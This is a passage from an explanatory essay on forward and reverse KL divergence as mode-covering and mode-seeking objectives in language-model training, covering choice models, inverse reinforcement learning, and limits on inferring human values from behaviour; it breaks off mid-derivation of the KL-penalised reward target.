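# Mode-covering and mode-seeking objectives as theories of what to learn from humans

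## What do mode-covering and mode-seeking mean?

Mode-covering and mode-seeking are two ways a statistical model can fit a probability distribution that it cannot reproduce exactly. A mode is a peak of the distribution, a region where much of the probability lies. A mode-covering fit gives some probability to everything that has probability in the original, even if that means putting too much between the peaks, where the original has little. A mode-seeking fit concentrates on one or a few peaks and drops the rest.

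Statisticians used these terms long before anyone applied them to large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Developers train these models partly on what people write, which is roughly mode-covering, and partly on what people approve of, which is roughly mode-seeking. Human opinion on contested matters usually has more than one peak, so it matters which peaks the model retains after training.

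### A language model as a distribution over texts

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Multiplying these probabilities along a passage gives the probability of the whole passage. The distribution over all passages is too large to list directly. Aboulalaâ (2026) counts roughly 10^470 possible texts of a hundred tokens in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*. To generate text, a computer draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it to the passage and repeats.

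A trained model is a probability distribution over texts, which can be closer to or further from the distribution that human writers produce. Aboulalaâ defines a passage's probability in the human distribution as its share of all passages of the same length. High probability then means "typical, not correct", so a popular misconception worded in the usual way has high probability.

Developers usually build a conversational model in several steps. In pretraining, they fit it to a large body of text by raising the probability of each token that actually came next. In supervised fine-tuning, they do the same with a much smaller set of model answers. Both steps are likelihood training, which makes the example texts as probable as possible under the model. The developers then show people pairs of answers to the same question, ask which is better, and use the choices to fit a reward model, a network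 that gives each answer a score. Chen and Arora (2024), in *Alignment*, a set of Princeton lecture slides, present the usual assumption behind the scores, the Bradley-Terry model. If answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), people choose A with probability 1/(1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))), so they choose an answer that scores one point higher about 73% of the time. The last step is reward training, in which the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. In mathematics or programming, an automatic checker can do the scoring instead. A penalty usually keeps the result close to the reference model, which is the language model before reward training.

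### Two ways to measure a mismatch

Let p be the distribution of the data and q the distribution of the model. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how badly q matches p, and it comes in two directions:

Forward KL: KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) [log p(x) − log q(x)]

Reverse KL: KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) [log q(x) − log p(x)]

Each sum runs over all possible outputs x. Natural logarithms give values in nats. Both quantities are zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Amos (2026) points out in *On Numerical Issues of Divergences Between Nearly Equal Distributions* that "forward" and "reverse" refer only to the order of the arguments.

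The order matters because it determines which distribution the average is taken over. The forward KL averages over the data. If people often write something to which the model gives almost no probability, log q(x) is a large negative number, p(x) gives it a large weight, and the divergence becomes large. Graduate Descent's *KL-Divergence as an Objective Function* includes a mnemonic for this from Philip Resnik: "When the truth comes first, you get the whole truth." The reverse KL averages over the model's own outputs. It becomes large when the model often produces something that people almost never write, but leaving out something people do write adds very little, since an output that the model never produces has no weight in the average.

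Likelihood training minimizes the forward KL, and the proof takes three lines. Suppose that the data consist of N texts x₁, …, x_N, and let p be the distribution that gives each of them the weight 1/N. Then

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log p(x) − Σ p(x) log q(x)

= (a constant that does not depend on q) − Σ p(x) log q(x)

= constant − (1/N) [log q(x₁) + … + log q(x_N)].

The bracket is the log-likelihood of the data. Increasing it decreases the forward KL by the same amount, up to the factor 1/N, so the model that maximizes the log-likelihood also minimizes the forward KL.

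Developers use the forward KL in pretraining because of the data they have, not because they compared the two directions and preferred its treatment of minorities. As the blog post *Pre-training and RL as minimizing KL* (2025) explains, pretraining has samples of human text but no formula for the probability that a human would write a given sentence. Among the f-divergences, a broad family of mismatch measures that includes both KLs, the forward KL is the only one whose gradient a training algorithm can estimate from samples alone. Reward training, by contrast, has a score for any answer but no stock of ideal answers to sample from. Maximizing that score minus the usual penalty amounts to minimizing a reverse KL to a target distribution that combines the reference model with the score.

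### A five-point example

Suppose people answer a survey about a divisive issue on a five-point scale from strongly against to strongly for. Nearly everyone chooses one end or the other. We have to choose between two models of their answers, neither of which is right. The even model gives all five positions the same probability, while the one-sided model gives nearly all the probability to one end.

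| | Strongly against | Somewhat against | Neutral | Somewhat for | Strongly for | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.45 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.45 | | |
| Even model | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| One-sided model | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.45 | 0.60 |

A statistician who minimizes the forward KL will choose the even model, and one who minimizes the reverse KL will choose the one-sided model. Nearly all of the disagreement comes from a few terms. In the forward KL of the one-sided model, the people who are strongly for contribute 0.45 × ln(0.45/0.01), or 1.71 nats. This exceeds the total, because the other four terms add up to slightly less than zero. In the reverse KL, the same people contribute 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.45), or −0.04, so leaving most of them out adds nothing to the total. The even model does raise the reverse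 KL by producing answers that hardly anyone gives. The neutral position alone adds 0.46 nats, and its two neighbours add 0.32 each.

The difference grows if the one-sided model's last 0.01 on "strongly for" moves to the opposite end of the scale. Its forward KL becomes infinite, but its reverse KL rises only from 0.60 to 0.66, which is still lower than the even model's. So a method that minimizes the reverse KL would choose this model over the even one, even though it gives zero probability to the view of 45% of the population.

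Both models misrepresent the public. The even model puts 60% of its probability on three positions that together are held by 10% of people. Anyone who learned about the public from its answers would think that most people have mild opinions or none, when the public is in fact split into two camps. The one-sided model produces answers that real people give, but it nearly erases one of the camps. Its mirror image, with 0.90 on "strongly for", has exactly the same reverse KL, so the starting point of the training or chance would determine which camp is erased. If the split were 50–40 instead of a tie, the model would normally favor the larger camp.

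### Where the terms come from

The vocabulary comes from approximate Bayesian inference, where researchers replace a complicated distribution with a simpler one that they can compute with. Minka (2005), in *Divergence measures and message passing*, described one group of divergences, including the reverse KL, as "mode-seeking", and also called them zero-forcing because the approximation must be zero wherever the original is. Minka called the opposite tendency "inclusive", a term from earlier work by Frey and colleagues, with "exclusive" as its counterpart. In the standard illustration, a single bell curve approximates a curve with two humps. Minimizing the forward KL gives a wide bell that stretches across both humps and may peak over the valley between them. Minimizing the reverse KL gives a narrow bell on one hump. Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*,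 credit this illustration to Christopher Bishop's 2006 textbook on pattern recognition.

Minka also worked through a smaller case that resembles the five-point example. Two yes-or-no variables are both "no" with probability 1/4 and both "yes" with probability 3/4, so they always agree. The approximation has to treat them as independent and therefore cannot represent this agreement. Minimizing the forward KL gives a model that matches each variable's own probabilities but assigns 3/8 of the probability to combinations that never happen. Minimizing the reverse KL gives a model in which both variables are always "yes". Minka did not say which was better, writing that "it depends on what properties of p you care about preserving." Minka was discussing numerical approximation, but the point applies to opinions and values with little change.

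### The contrast needs a model that cannot match its target

In each of these examples, the model is restricted in a way that rules out the true distribution. The bell curve can't have two humps, the two variables can't depend on each other, and the survey modeller has to choose between two bad candidates. Without the restriction, the contrast between mode-covering and mode-seeking disappears. If the modeller can set the five probabilities freely, both divergences reach their minimum of zero at 0.45, 0.04, 0.02, 0.04, 0.45. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this by fitting two kinds of model to a two-humped distribution. A bell curve covered both humps under one direction of the divergence and settled on a single hump under the other. A flexible model with a separate probability for each outcome recovered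 both humps under either direction.

On a single survey question, a language model is more like the flexible model than the bell curve, since it outputs a probability for every token and can therefore produce any five probabilities that sum to one. But the same parameters have to serve an enormous number of contexts at once. Zucchet and Linderman studied a toy version of this problem, in which a small network has to reproduce a different next-token distribution for each of many contexts. The direction of the KL made almost no difference when there were few enough contexts for the network to match them all, but the two directions gave different results when there were more than it could fit.

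They measured the results by entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. It is zero if one outcome is certain and highest if all outcomes are equally likely. For the forward KL, they proved that at the end of training the model's average entropy equals the target's entropy plus the remaining forward KL, so any remaining mismatch makes the model more spread out than the target. The even model in the survey also satisfies this equation. The entropy of people's positions is 1.05 nats, the forward KL is 0.56, and the even model's entropy is their sum, 1.61. The one-sided model's entropy is only 0.42. The reverse KL was less predictable. It usually lowered entropy below that of the target, as the label "mode-seeking" suggests, but in the toy model it raised entropy once the task became too hard.

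For likelihood training, the rule implies that a model's entropy should equal its training loss. Zucchet and Linderman tested this on OLMo 2, a family of openly released language models with public training data, and found a close match both after pretraining and after supervised fine-tuning. They conclude that pretrained models err by placing probability on texts outside the human distribution, which is mode-covering behavior, rather than by being overconfident about common texts. The size of this error is unclear because nobody knows the entropy of human text.

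The evidence on the reverse KL comes mostly from distillation, in which developers train a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". Distillation is a clean test because the teacher's probabilities are available, so researchers can compute the KL divergence in either direction. The findings appear to conflict. Wu, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models*, argue that neither mode-covering nor mode-seeking occurs when both models are language models, and that the two directions share the same optimization objective. *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) replies that this equivalence assumes a student with enough capacity and training that reaches the exact optimum, and that these assumptions rarely hold.

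Measurements with small students support the reply. In *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), a student with 546 million parameters learned from a teacher with 1.82 billion. It reached a cross-entropy (the average negative log-probability of real text, where lower is better) of 2.42 nats with the forward KL and 2.70 with the reverse. The gap shows that the two versions of the student did not both match the teacher, since they would then have had the same score. It doesn't prove that the forward direction is better, because cross-entropy is itself a forward measure and favors a student trained in that direction. Zucchet and Linderman distilled three teachers of different sizes into a much smaller model on mathematics problems. For all three teachers, the forward KL raised the student's entropy and the reverse KL lowered it. Whether the student learned from its own answers or from the teacher's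 made little difference to this pattern.

Capacity is only part of the condition, because training also has to reach the optimum. Amos gives the gradients, which tell a training algorithm how strongly to push each output's probability up or down. Suppose the one-sided survey model is now free to take any shape. On the neglected position, "strongly for", the forward KL produces an upward push of 0.45 − 0.01 = 0.44. The reverse KL's push is only about 0.044, a tenth as much, because it is multiplied by the model's own probability. When that probability is 0.001, the forward push is more than sixty times as large. Both directions have the same optimum, but a view that has almost vanished from the model comes back very slowly under the reverse KL, and training may well stop before it does. The blog post on pretraining and reinforcement learning reports a similar experience. Its author and a colleague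 accidentally minimized the reverse KL in some early pretraining experiments, and the models quickly collapsed into producing texts that were much more alike than those of their forward-KL models. The post gives no figures, so this is only weak evidence.

A mode-covering objective covers only the distribution that the current training step aims at. If the fine-tuning examples contain only one side of a debate, a perfect mode-covering fit will contain only that side as well. Supervised fine-tuning is mode-covering because it maximizes likelihood, yet the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it as preserving less of a model's earlier knowledge than reinforcement learning does. In the textbook's account, supervised fine-tuning spreads probability over the new examples and away from the model's earlier behavior, while reinforcement learning can move one mode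 toward high-scoring answers and leave an older one alone.

### Two stances on human data

Chen and Arora associate the forward KL with imitation and the reverse KL with learning from feedback. They add in passing that in alignment (the effort to make AI systems act in line with human values), the model should give some outputs a probability of zero or close to it. This introduces a judgment that the mathematics so far has lacked, that some of what people write should not be learned. Minimizing the forward KL to human text cannot take that judgment into account. If 5% of human replies to a certain kind of question are cruel, a model that fits them perfectly will also give cruel replies to such questions 5% of the time.

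Each objective can be read as a stance on what there is to learn from humans, although developers adopted both mainly because they could compute them, and a developer can use either without believing anything in particular about human values. On the mode-covering stance, a model should learn the proportions in human data. An opinion held by 45% of people should appear in about 45% of the answers, and a model that drops it has made an error. Anyone defending this stance has to explain why common behavior deserves to be copied. On the mode-seeking stance, the proportions are only a starting point. Human text supplies a range of possible answers, and a score, fitted to people's comparisons or computed by a checker, determines how much of each should remain. Defenders of this stance have to explain why anyone should trust the score.

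## When is the frequency of a behavior evidence that people value it?

Copying the proportions in human data amounts to copying human values only if people do a thing more often the more they value it. Economists, psychologists and roboticists work with an exact version of this assumption, the exponential choice model. Let u(x) be the value of option x to the people choosing. They choose x with probability

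p(x) = exp(u(x)/T) / Z,

where Z is the sum of exp(u(y)/T) over all available options y and makes the probabilities add up to one. The number T, the temperature, measures how loosely choice follows value. When T is close to zero, nearly everyone takes the best option. When T is very large, people choose almost at random. Taking logarithms turns the formula around:

u(x) = T log p(x) + constant.

The constant is the same for every option, so it cancels when options are compared, and the frequencies give the differences in value in units of T. In the five-point survey, 45% of people were strongly for and 2% were neutral, so strong support would be more valuable than neutrality by T ln(0.45/0.02), or about 3.1T. This conclusion is odd, because the neutral people may be quite content with their view.

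### From Luce's axiom to the exponential formula

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959 that the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on the other options available. If people choose tea twice as often as coffee, adding juice to the menu should not change that ratio. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) explains that each option therefore has a positive desirability, and people choose it with a probability equal to its share of the total desirability. Setting desirability equal to exp(u(x)/T) is a further assumption. Luce's axiom gives no reason to set the gap between two survey positions at 3.1T rather than some other amount.

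The economist Daniel McFadden, who recalls in Access Magazine that he drew on Luce and others, reached the same formula from differences in taste. Economists call his version the multinomial logit model, and *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule* (Alós-Ferrer and Mihm, 2024) treats it as equivalent to Luce's rule. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the model with dinner recipes. Each recipe has a base value that everyone shares, plus a random bonus that differs from person to person, and everyone picks the recipe they like best. If the bonuses follow a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, the exponential formula gives the share of people who pick each recipe.

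The same choice frequencies, described by the same formula, can come from people who share the same tastes but sometimes make mistakes, or from people with different tastes who choose without error. What a model should learn depends on which is true. A model that drops the rarer choices improves on its data if those choices are mistakes, but if they reflect some people's tastes, it fails to represent those people.

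### Inferring what taxi drivers want

Economists have used the formula since the 1970s to estimate preferences from people's choices. Machine learning researchers later applied it to a similar problem, inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring a reward from behavior rather than finding behavior that earns a given reward. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used GPS records of more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They assumed that a route's reward is a weighted sum of 22 features, such as miles of interstate and number of left turns, and set out to find the weights.

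Many sets of weights explain any given behavior. If every weight is zero, for instance, all routes are equally good and whatever the drivers did was optimal. Ziebart and colleagues therefore chose the probability distribution over routes that has the highest entropy while matching the average features of the drivers' routes. Maximizing entropy keeps the distribution from favoring any route without a reason in the data. The solution is the exponential choice model, in which a route's probability is proportional to exp(reward), with T absorbed into the weights.

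Ziebart and colleagues fit the weights by maximum likelihood, so they too minimize a forward KL, from the drivers' routes to the model's. The gradient for each feature's weight is the drivers' average for that feature minus the model's. If the drivers' routes include more interstate than the model's, the weight on interstate rises. Fitting stops when the averages match. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call a later form of this method the most popular formulation of inverse reinforcement learning.

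Unlike a language model, the route model is restricted to 22 features, so evidence about one route bears on others, and the weights can be used to evaluate roads that no driver in the sample took. Without any such restriction, the best fit is the observed frequencies, and the inferred value of each option is just its log frequency.

Matching the average features of the drivers' routes also guarantees the same average reward, provided that the drivers' true reward is a weighted sum of those features. This holds whatever the weights are, so the copier does as well as the drivers even if it infers the wrong weights. But it does no better than they do, because it matches their bad turns along with their good ones.

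### The red bus and the blue bus

Suppose that half the commuters in a town drive and half take the bus, and that all the buses are blue. The formula makes car and bus equally good. The bus company then paints half its buses red. Nobody cares about the color, so 50% of commuters still drive, 25% ride a red bus and 25% a blue one. Now the formula gives

u(car) − u(red bus) = T ln(0.50/0.25) = T ln 2 ≈ 0.69T,

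and the same for the blue bus. The car has become better than either bus, though nobody's values changed. TU Berlin's *Discussion of modeling assumptions*, a set of teaching notes on transport models, introduces this as perhaps the most famous case in which Luce's assumption is too strong. Used for prediction, the formula fails in the other direction. If all three options have equal value, each should get a third of the commuters, so some drivers would have to leave their cars at home because of the paint.

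Bobu and colleagues asked 80 people online to choose a path around an obstacle on a grid. When there was one good path on each side, 47.5% went left. Other participants saw the same left path with three similar paths on the right. The exponential model predicted that the left path's share would fall to 23%, but 41% still chose it. The 41% is a rough estimate because it is based on only 37 people's choices, but it was significantly different from 23% and not from 47.5%. People seem to have chosen a side first, then a path on that side.

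Their remedy is to divide each option's weight by the amount of similar material around it. The red bus and the blue bus then each count as half an option, so together they have the same weight as the car again. But someone has to decide what counts as similar. For a commuter who is proud of the town's old blue buses, the red ones are a different option, and the correction would hide a real preference.

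Splitting choices among similar answers can even reverse a majority. Xu and colleagues consider a population in which 60% prefer one kind of answer and 40% another. When people are offered one answer of each kind, they choose 60–40. When they are offered two of the popular kind and one of the other, they choose 30–30–40, and a model built on Luce's assumption scores the unpopular answer higher than either popular one, by ln(4/3). Xu and colleagues reproduced this reversal with a reward model and simulated human judges who picked the more informative answers about 70% of the time. The reward model agreed with the judges on about 70% of test cases when it was trained on pairs, but did worse than chance when it was trained on sets of four that each contained three informative answers. Training on pairs does not remove every form of the problem. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust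 AI Alignment*, prove that adding near-copies of an answer to a comparison dataset can also change the scores that the standard method learns from pairs. They also propose giving similar answers less weight, as Xu and colleagues do.

### Synonyms and copies

The red bus/blue bus problem is common in language because there are many ways to say the same thing. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Surface Form Competition* that "computer" and "PC" compete for probability even where they mean the same, so the most probable string may not express the most probable answer. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that in a multiple-choice test, this competition cannot change which option wins if the probability outside the listed options is smaller than the gap between the top two. With 0.55 on one option, 0.30 on the next and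 0.15 on everything else, the second option would still lose, 0.45 to 0.55, even if all the rest belonged to its synonyms.

Open-ended writing has no such bound. An idea that takes a thousand words has far more possible wordings than one that takes ten, so each wording is far rarer, and treating log frequency as a measure of value would make every long answer look disliked. Xu and colleagues show a problem in the opposite direction, with a training method that aims to reflect the population's range of preferences. The method uses the log-probability of a text as its reward and fits it to people's choices, so the number of ways to word an idea affects how often the model expresses it. Suppose again that 60% prefer the first idea and 40% the second. The fit makes each wording of the first 1.5 times as probable as each wording of the second. If both have ten wordings, the model expresses the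 first idea 60% of the time, as intended. If the second has n wordings instead, the model expresses the first idea 15/(15 + n) of the time, which is 13% for a hundred wordings and 1.5% for a thousand.

Copying has the opposite effect to splitting, because it raises the frequency of a single text. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, found one 61-word English sentence more than 60,000 times in C4, a widely used collection of web text. By the formula, this sentence comes out better than one that appears once by T ln 60,000, or about 11T, which is sixteen times the car's spurious advantage. Models trained on such data copied over 1% of their unprompted output word for word from the training data. Models trained on deduplicated data produced memorized text ten times less often and needed fewer training steps to reach the same or better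 accuracy.

Copying carries some information, because people choose what to repost. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes removing every duplicate across all of a dataset's web crawls. The 10% of one old crawl that survived was worse than the 90% removed. The surviving pages, which nobody had wanted to copy, had more advertisements and more incoherent lists of keywords.

In *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) separated the two effects. They drew four equal-sized samples from the same filtered web text and trained a seven-billion-parameter model on each.

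| What the sample contains | Average over 22 tests | MMLU (four-option exam questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Copies in their original proportions | 34.1 | 25.1 |
| A random draw after reducing every document to one copy | 41.7 | 28.5 |
| A random draw from the full collection, with few repeats but a better chance for much-copied documents | 44.4 | 42.2 |
| One copy of each document that had at least seven duplicates | 45.8 | 40.0 |

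Reproducing the documents' natural proportions gave the worst model, which did no better than guessing on the exam questions. Yet frequent copying was a good reason to include a document once. The last sample discarded over 96% of the documents and still had the best average test score. Test scores are quite different from what people value, but I think in both cases a count can be good evidence for choosing something and a bad guide to how often to repeat it.

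Developers differ in how they use duplication as evidence of quality. *K2-V2* (2025), the report on an openly documented language model, describes training on three copies of a web document that had two to five duplicates and ten copies of one that had more than a thousand, but warns that duplication is only an indirect sign of quality. *FineWeb2* (2025) objects to that scheme because it favors the most-copied documents, which are generally of lower quality. It used the share of documents removed by its quality filters as a rough measure, and found that in most of the languages checked, pages with no copies and pages with the most copies both scored poorly. The *xGen-small Technical Report* (2025) recommends recording the number of copies and treating it as one signal of quality among many. The "human distribution" that a model learns in pretraining therefore already reflects developers'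 decisions about which frequencies to preserve.

### Who writes, and what they leave out

Even a perfect count of texts would measure what people write about, which differs from what they do. Jonathan Gordon and Benjamin Van Durme called this reporting bias in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013). Web text mentions people being murdered more often than it mentions them inhaling, because people seldom bother to mention breathing. Kept promises also rarely make a story, so the ordinary decency that people rely on most may appear least often in text.

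Writers are also an unrepresentative sample of speakers. *FineWeb2* covers 1,868 combinations of language and script, and in 70% of them more than half the documents come from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. A model that inferred values from those frequencies would attribute the interests of translators and encyclopedia editors to speakers in general. The machine learning researchers Steinhardt and Evans make a similar point about records of online behavior. Many people have little access to a computer, so such records can't reveal their values. The records are also incomplete for people who do have access. A website may log every evening a student spends reading course notes, but probably not the exam or internship the reading was for.

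Frequencies also depend on what people could do and what they knew. An observer who wrongly believes that someone could have taken an action may conclude that the person was determined to avoid it. In the bus example, a town with no bus service would have a bus frequency of zero, so the formula would give bus travel a value of minus infinity. An observer can also be wrong about what someone knew. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of a man who walks to a café that has already closed. An observer who assumes he knew the opening hours will infer that he likes walks.

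### Mistakes that repeat

The exponential model allows for error, but under it a better option must always be more common than a worse one, so any mistake that most people make looks like a preference. Rohin Shah, who has studied how to infer rewards from biased behavior, told Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP that the model could explain a systematic mistake as error only if people's mental coin came up tails every time.

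Steinhardt and Evans worked through a case of procrastination. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task that she cares about, and she leaves it to the last day. They ran an inference that treated her as rational apart from random noise. After she had waited six days, it gave a high probability that the task was worth less to her than the effort of doing it. A second inference from the same observations allowed that Alice might give too much weight to the present, and it never led to that conclusion.

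More data of the same sort may not help. In another of their examples, someone does a boring job for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model that assumes the person enjoys boredom predicts 99% of the days correctly. A model with the right goal but small errors about how the work leads to it could easily do worse. Fitting by likelihood favors accurate prediction, and here two models with opposite accounts of what the person wants differ only slightly in accuracy.

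Common falsehoods are the best-known case in language models. People repeat them without valuing false beliefs, and many would choose the correct answer if they saw both. *TruthfulQA* (2021), by Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans, tests models on 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of popular misconceptions. The best model tested answered 58% truthfully, against 94% for people. Larger models fit human text more closely, and the largest were generally the least truthful. Later models did much better, but OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) suggests that likelihood training was not the main reason. GPT-4 scored only slightly above GPT-3.5 before training on human feedback, and much higher after it.

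### Why behavior alone cannot separate values from biases

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behavior alone is not enough to learn people's biases along with their values. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns any reward function into behavior and contains all the person's rationality and bias. An observer sees only the behavior that the two produce together.

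A woman who eats cake every day may love cake and pursue it sensibly, she may want to be healthy but have little self-control, or she may hate cake and reliably do the opposite of what she wants. All three explanations predict the same behavior, so watching her for longer won't decide between them. In general, for any behavior and any reward function, there is a planner that would produce that behavior from that reward function. This is true even if the observer knows what the person would do in every possible situation.

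Scientists usually deal with such ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward, and they find three absurd explanations that are about as short as any can be:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner produces the observed behavior regardless.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do at each moment, and the planner is perfectly rational.
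- The person wants to avoid exactly what they do at each moment, and the planner is perfectly irrational.

A sensible account of a person's behavior has to include the details of human bias, such as how strongly an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay for chocolate, so it is probably longer than an account that omits them. This is a conjecture supported by examples rather than a proof. The argument is firmer that simplicity cannot be used to distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite, because reversing both the reward and the planner leaves the behavior unchanged and adds almost nothing to the length of the program.

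The exponential model has the same symmetry. Replacing u with −u and T with −T leaves exp(u/T), and therefore every probability, unchanged. The frequencies are equally consistent with people tending to choose what they like and tending to choose what they dislike. Everyone who uses the model rightly assumes that T is positive, but this assumption does not come from the frequencies. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, and connect their result to David Hume's argument that statements about what is do not imply any statement about what ought to be.

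They don't conclude that the task is hopeless. People often agree when they judge one another's wants and mistakes, so people must share some normative assumptions. Experiments by Shah and his colleagues on simulated people show that even a modest assumption can help considerably. When they trained a neural network to learn the planner and the reward together with no further guidance, acting on the learned reward earned about zero on average. Starting the planner close to perfect rationality and then adjusting it to fit the behavior worked reasonably well, by Shah's account. Another version gave the network some tasks whose rewards it already knew, so that it could learn the biases there and apply them to other tasks.

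### When frequency is good evidence

Despite these objections, Shah now largely defends the exponential model. He told Filan that a model of human choice mainly needs to give every action a reasonable probability and better actions a higher one, and that the exponential formula is a sensible way to do both. It will learn more slowly than a model with the right biases built in, and it will go wrong where people make systematic mistakes, but most attempts to write down the biases by hand will also be wrong.

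The statistical case for treating frequency as evidence rests on averaging many judgments. Suppose that each of 1,001 people picks the better of two options with probability 0.55, independently of the others. The majority will be right about 99.9% of the time. If they all copy the same person instead, the majority will be right only 55% of the time. So the strength of the evidence depends on how many separate judgments produced the frequency. A sentence that appears 60,000 times because it is part of a website template reflects at most one judgment. If 60,000 people each decided to quote it, the count would be stronger evidence, although they might still share a misconception.

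Common practice can also contain knowledge that nobody can put into words. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), Joseph Henrich describes how Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon remove cyanide from bitter manioc by scraping, grating, washing and waiting over several days. Boiling alone would remove the bitter taste and prevent the immediate symptoms, so a cook who kept only the steps with an obvious purpose could poison her family over years. Someone would learn more by copying the women than by asking them to justify each step.

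The taxi drivers are a milder example. Ziebart and colleagues' fitted model predicted routes that shared 79% of their distance with the ones drivers took, compared with 72% for a model that assumed drivers simply want the fastest route. The drivers were evidently weighing other things, and the fitted model represented some of them as penalties in seconds for turns and road types, which few drivers could have stated. The test measured prediction, so it doesn't prove that the drivers' routes were better. But they probably were, because the drivers drove for a living, found out quickly when a route was slow, and had much the same roads to choose from. Frequency is better evidence of what people value when they face the consequences of a choice soon and often than when a practice spreads because it is easy to repeat, as with much of what people write online about politics or medicine.

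### Prediction and action

One can object that likelihood training doesn't assume frequency is evidence of value, because it only estimates how often people write things. A meteorologist who forecasts a 70% chance of rain isn't expressing a preference for rain, and a language model that gives a popular misconception a high probability may be predicting human text very well. The objection describes the training objective correctly, since the forward KL contains p and q but no u.

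Using a predictor of human behavior to choose actions assumes that people value what they often do. Ziebart and colleagues wanted their model both to predict where a driver would go and to recommend routes. If taxi drivers habitually miss a good shortcut, a prediction should include the mistake and a recommendation should not, but the model uses the same weights for both. Similarly, when a chatbot trained to predict human writing gives medical advice, the probability that a person would have written that advice becomes the probability that a patient receives it. *What is ambitious value learning?*, an essay on the AI safety site Alignment Forum, argues that imitation can at best match human performance, and that doing better requires learning what people care about, which requires a good account of their mistakes.

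How the developer uses the predictor also matters. Sampling answers at random from the model repeats human errors at the human rate. Always taking the most probable answer treats the most common answer as the best. This applies the exponential model literally, so it has the same problem with synonyms. Asking for the answer a careful physician would write changes whose frequencies count, and it relies on the developer's judgment that physicians are the right people to copy.

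## What does reward training aim at, and is it mode-seeking?

Training a model to copy careful physicians changes whose behavior it learns from, but it is still copying. Reward training adds a separate judgment of how good each answer is. The result depends on where that judgment comes from and how much weight it gets relative to how common each answer is in human text.

### Scores from people are frequencies too

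When the judgment comes from people, developers usually learn it by adjusting the scores until the Bradley-Terry model makes the judges' recorded choices as probable as possible (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024, *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*). This is likelihood training again, with choices as the data instead of texts, so it minimizes a forward KL from those choices to the ones that the scores predict. The Bradley-Terry formula is the exponential choice model with two options and a temperature of 1.

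Suppose 100 people compare A with B and 60 choose A. If nothing else in the data bears on this pair, the best fit is r(A) − r(B) = ln(60/40), or about 0.41. So the fitted reward still depends on frequency, in this case how often people choose A over B.

Judgments are better evidence than text in some ways. Copying a sentence 60,000 times doesn't raise its score, and judges can approve of an ordinary kindness that nobody would bother to write about. But a misconception that most judges share still looks like a preference, and a weak preference counts as much as a strong one. The judges are also a particular group. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that most projects hired crowdworkers only from the United States, or from the United States and Southeast Asia. In two well-known projects, the workers agreed on only 68%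 and 72% of comparisons. If the judges split in the same proportion on every pair, 72% agreement would mean that 83% chose the more popular answer, a score gap of about 1.6.

An automatic checker gives a correct answer 1 and an incorrect one 0, regardless of how many people would have written or liked either. A proof that one mathematician in a thousand would think of scores the same as the textbook proof. The developer's judgment goes into the checker's rule. Such rules work well for arithmetic and for programs with tests, but nobody has a comparable one for whether a joke is cruel.

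### What reward alone would produce

If a developer maximizes only the expected score, Σ q(x) r(x), the optimal model always gives the top-scoring answer. The expected score is an average of the scores r(x), weighted by the model's probabilities q(x), so it is highest when all the probability is on the top-scoring answer. If one birthday poem scores 9.01 and the next best scores 9.00, the optimal model writes the first poem for everyone.

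Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and argue that better data or a better search would not prevent it, because the optimum would still be a single text even if the scores captured human preferences perfectly. They consider the objection that a single best output may be all anyone wants in translation or summarization. They reply that a full distribution also shows how uncertain the model is, and that the single most probable output is often poor.

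Checkers create a different problem, because many answers tie for the top score. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, shows that every distribution confined to correct answers then has the same expected reward of 1. A model that always repeats one valid proof therefore scores the same as a model that uses every valid proof, so some other part of training must determine which one results.

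### The target with a KL penalty

The usual penalty subtracts β times the reverse KL from the trained model q to the reference model π_ref:

J(q) = Σ q(x) r(x) − β KL(q‖π_ref)

= −β Σ q(x) [log q(x) − log π_ref(x) − r(x)/β].

Now define a target distribution

p*(x) = π_ref(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

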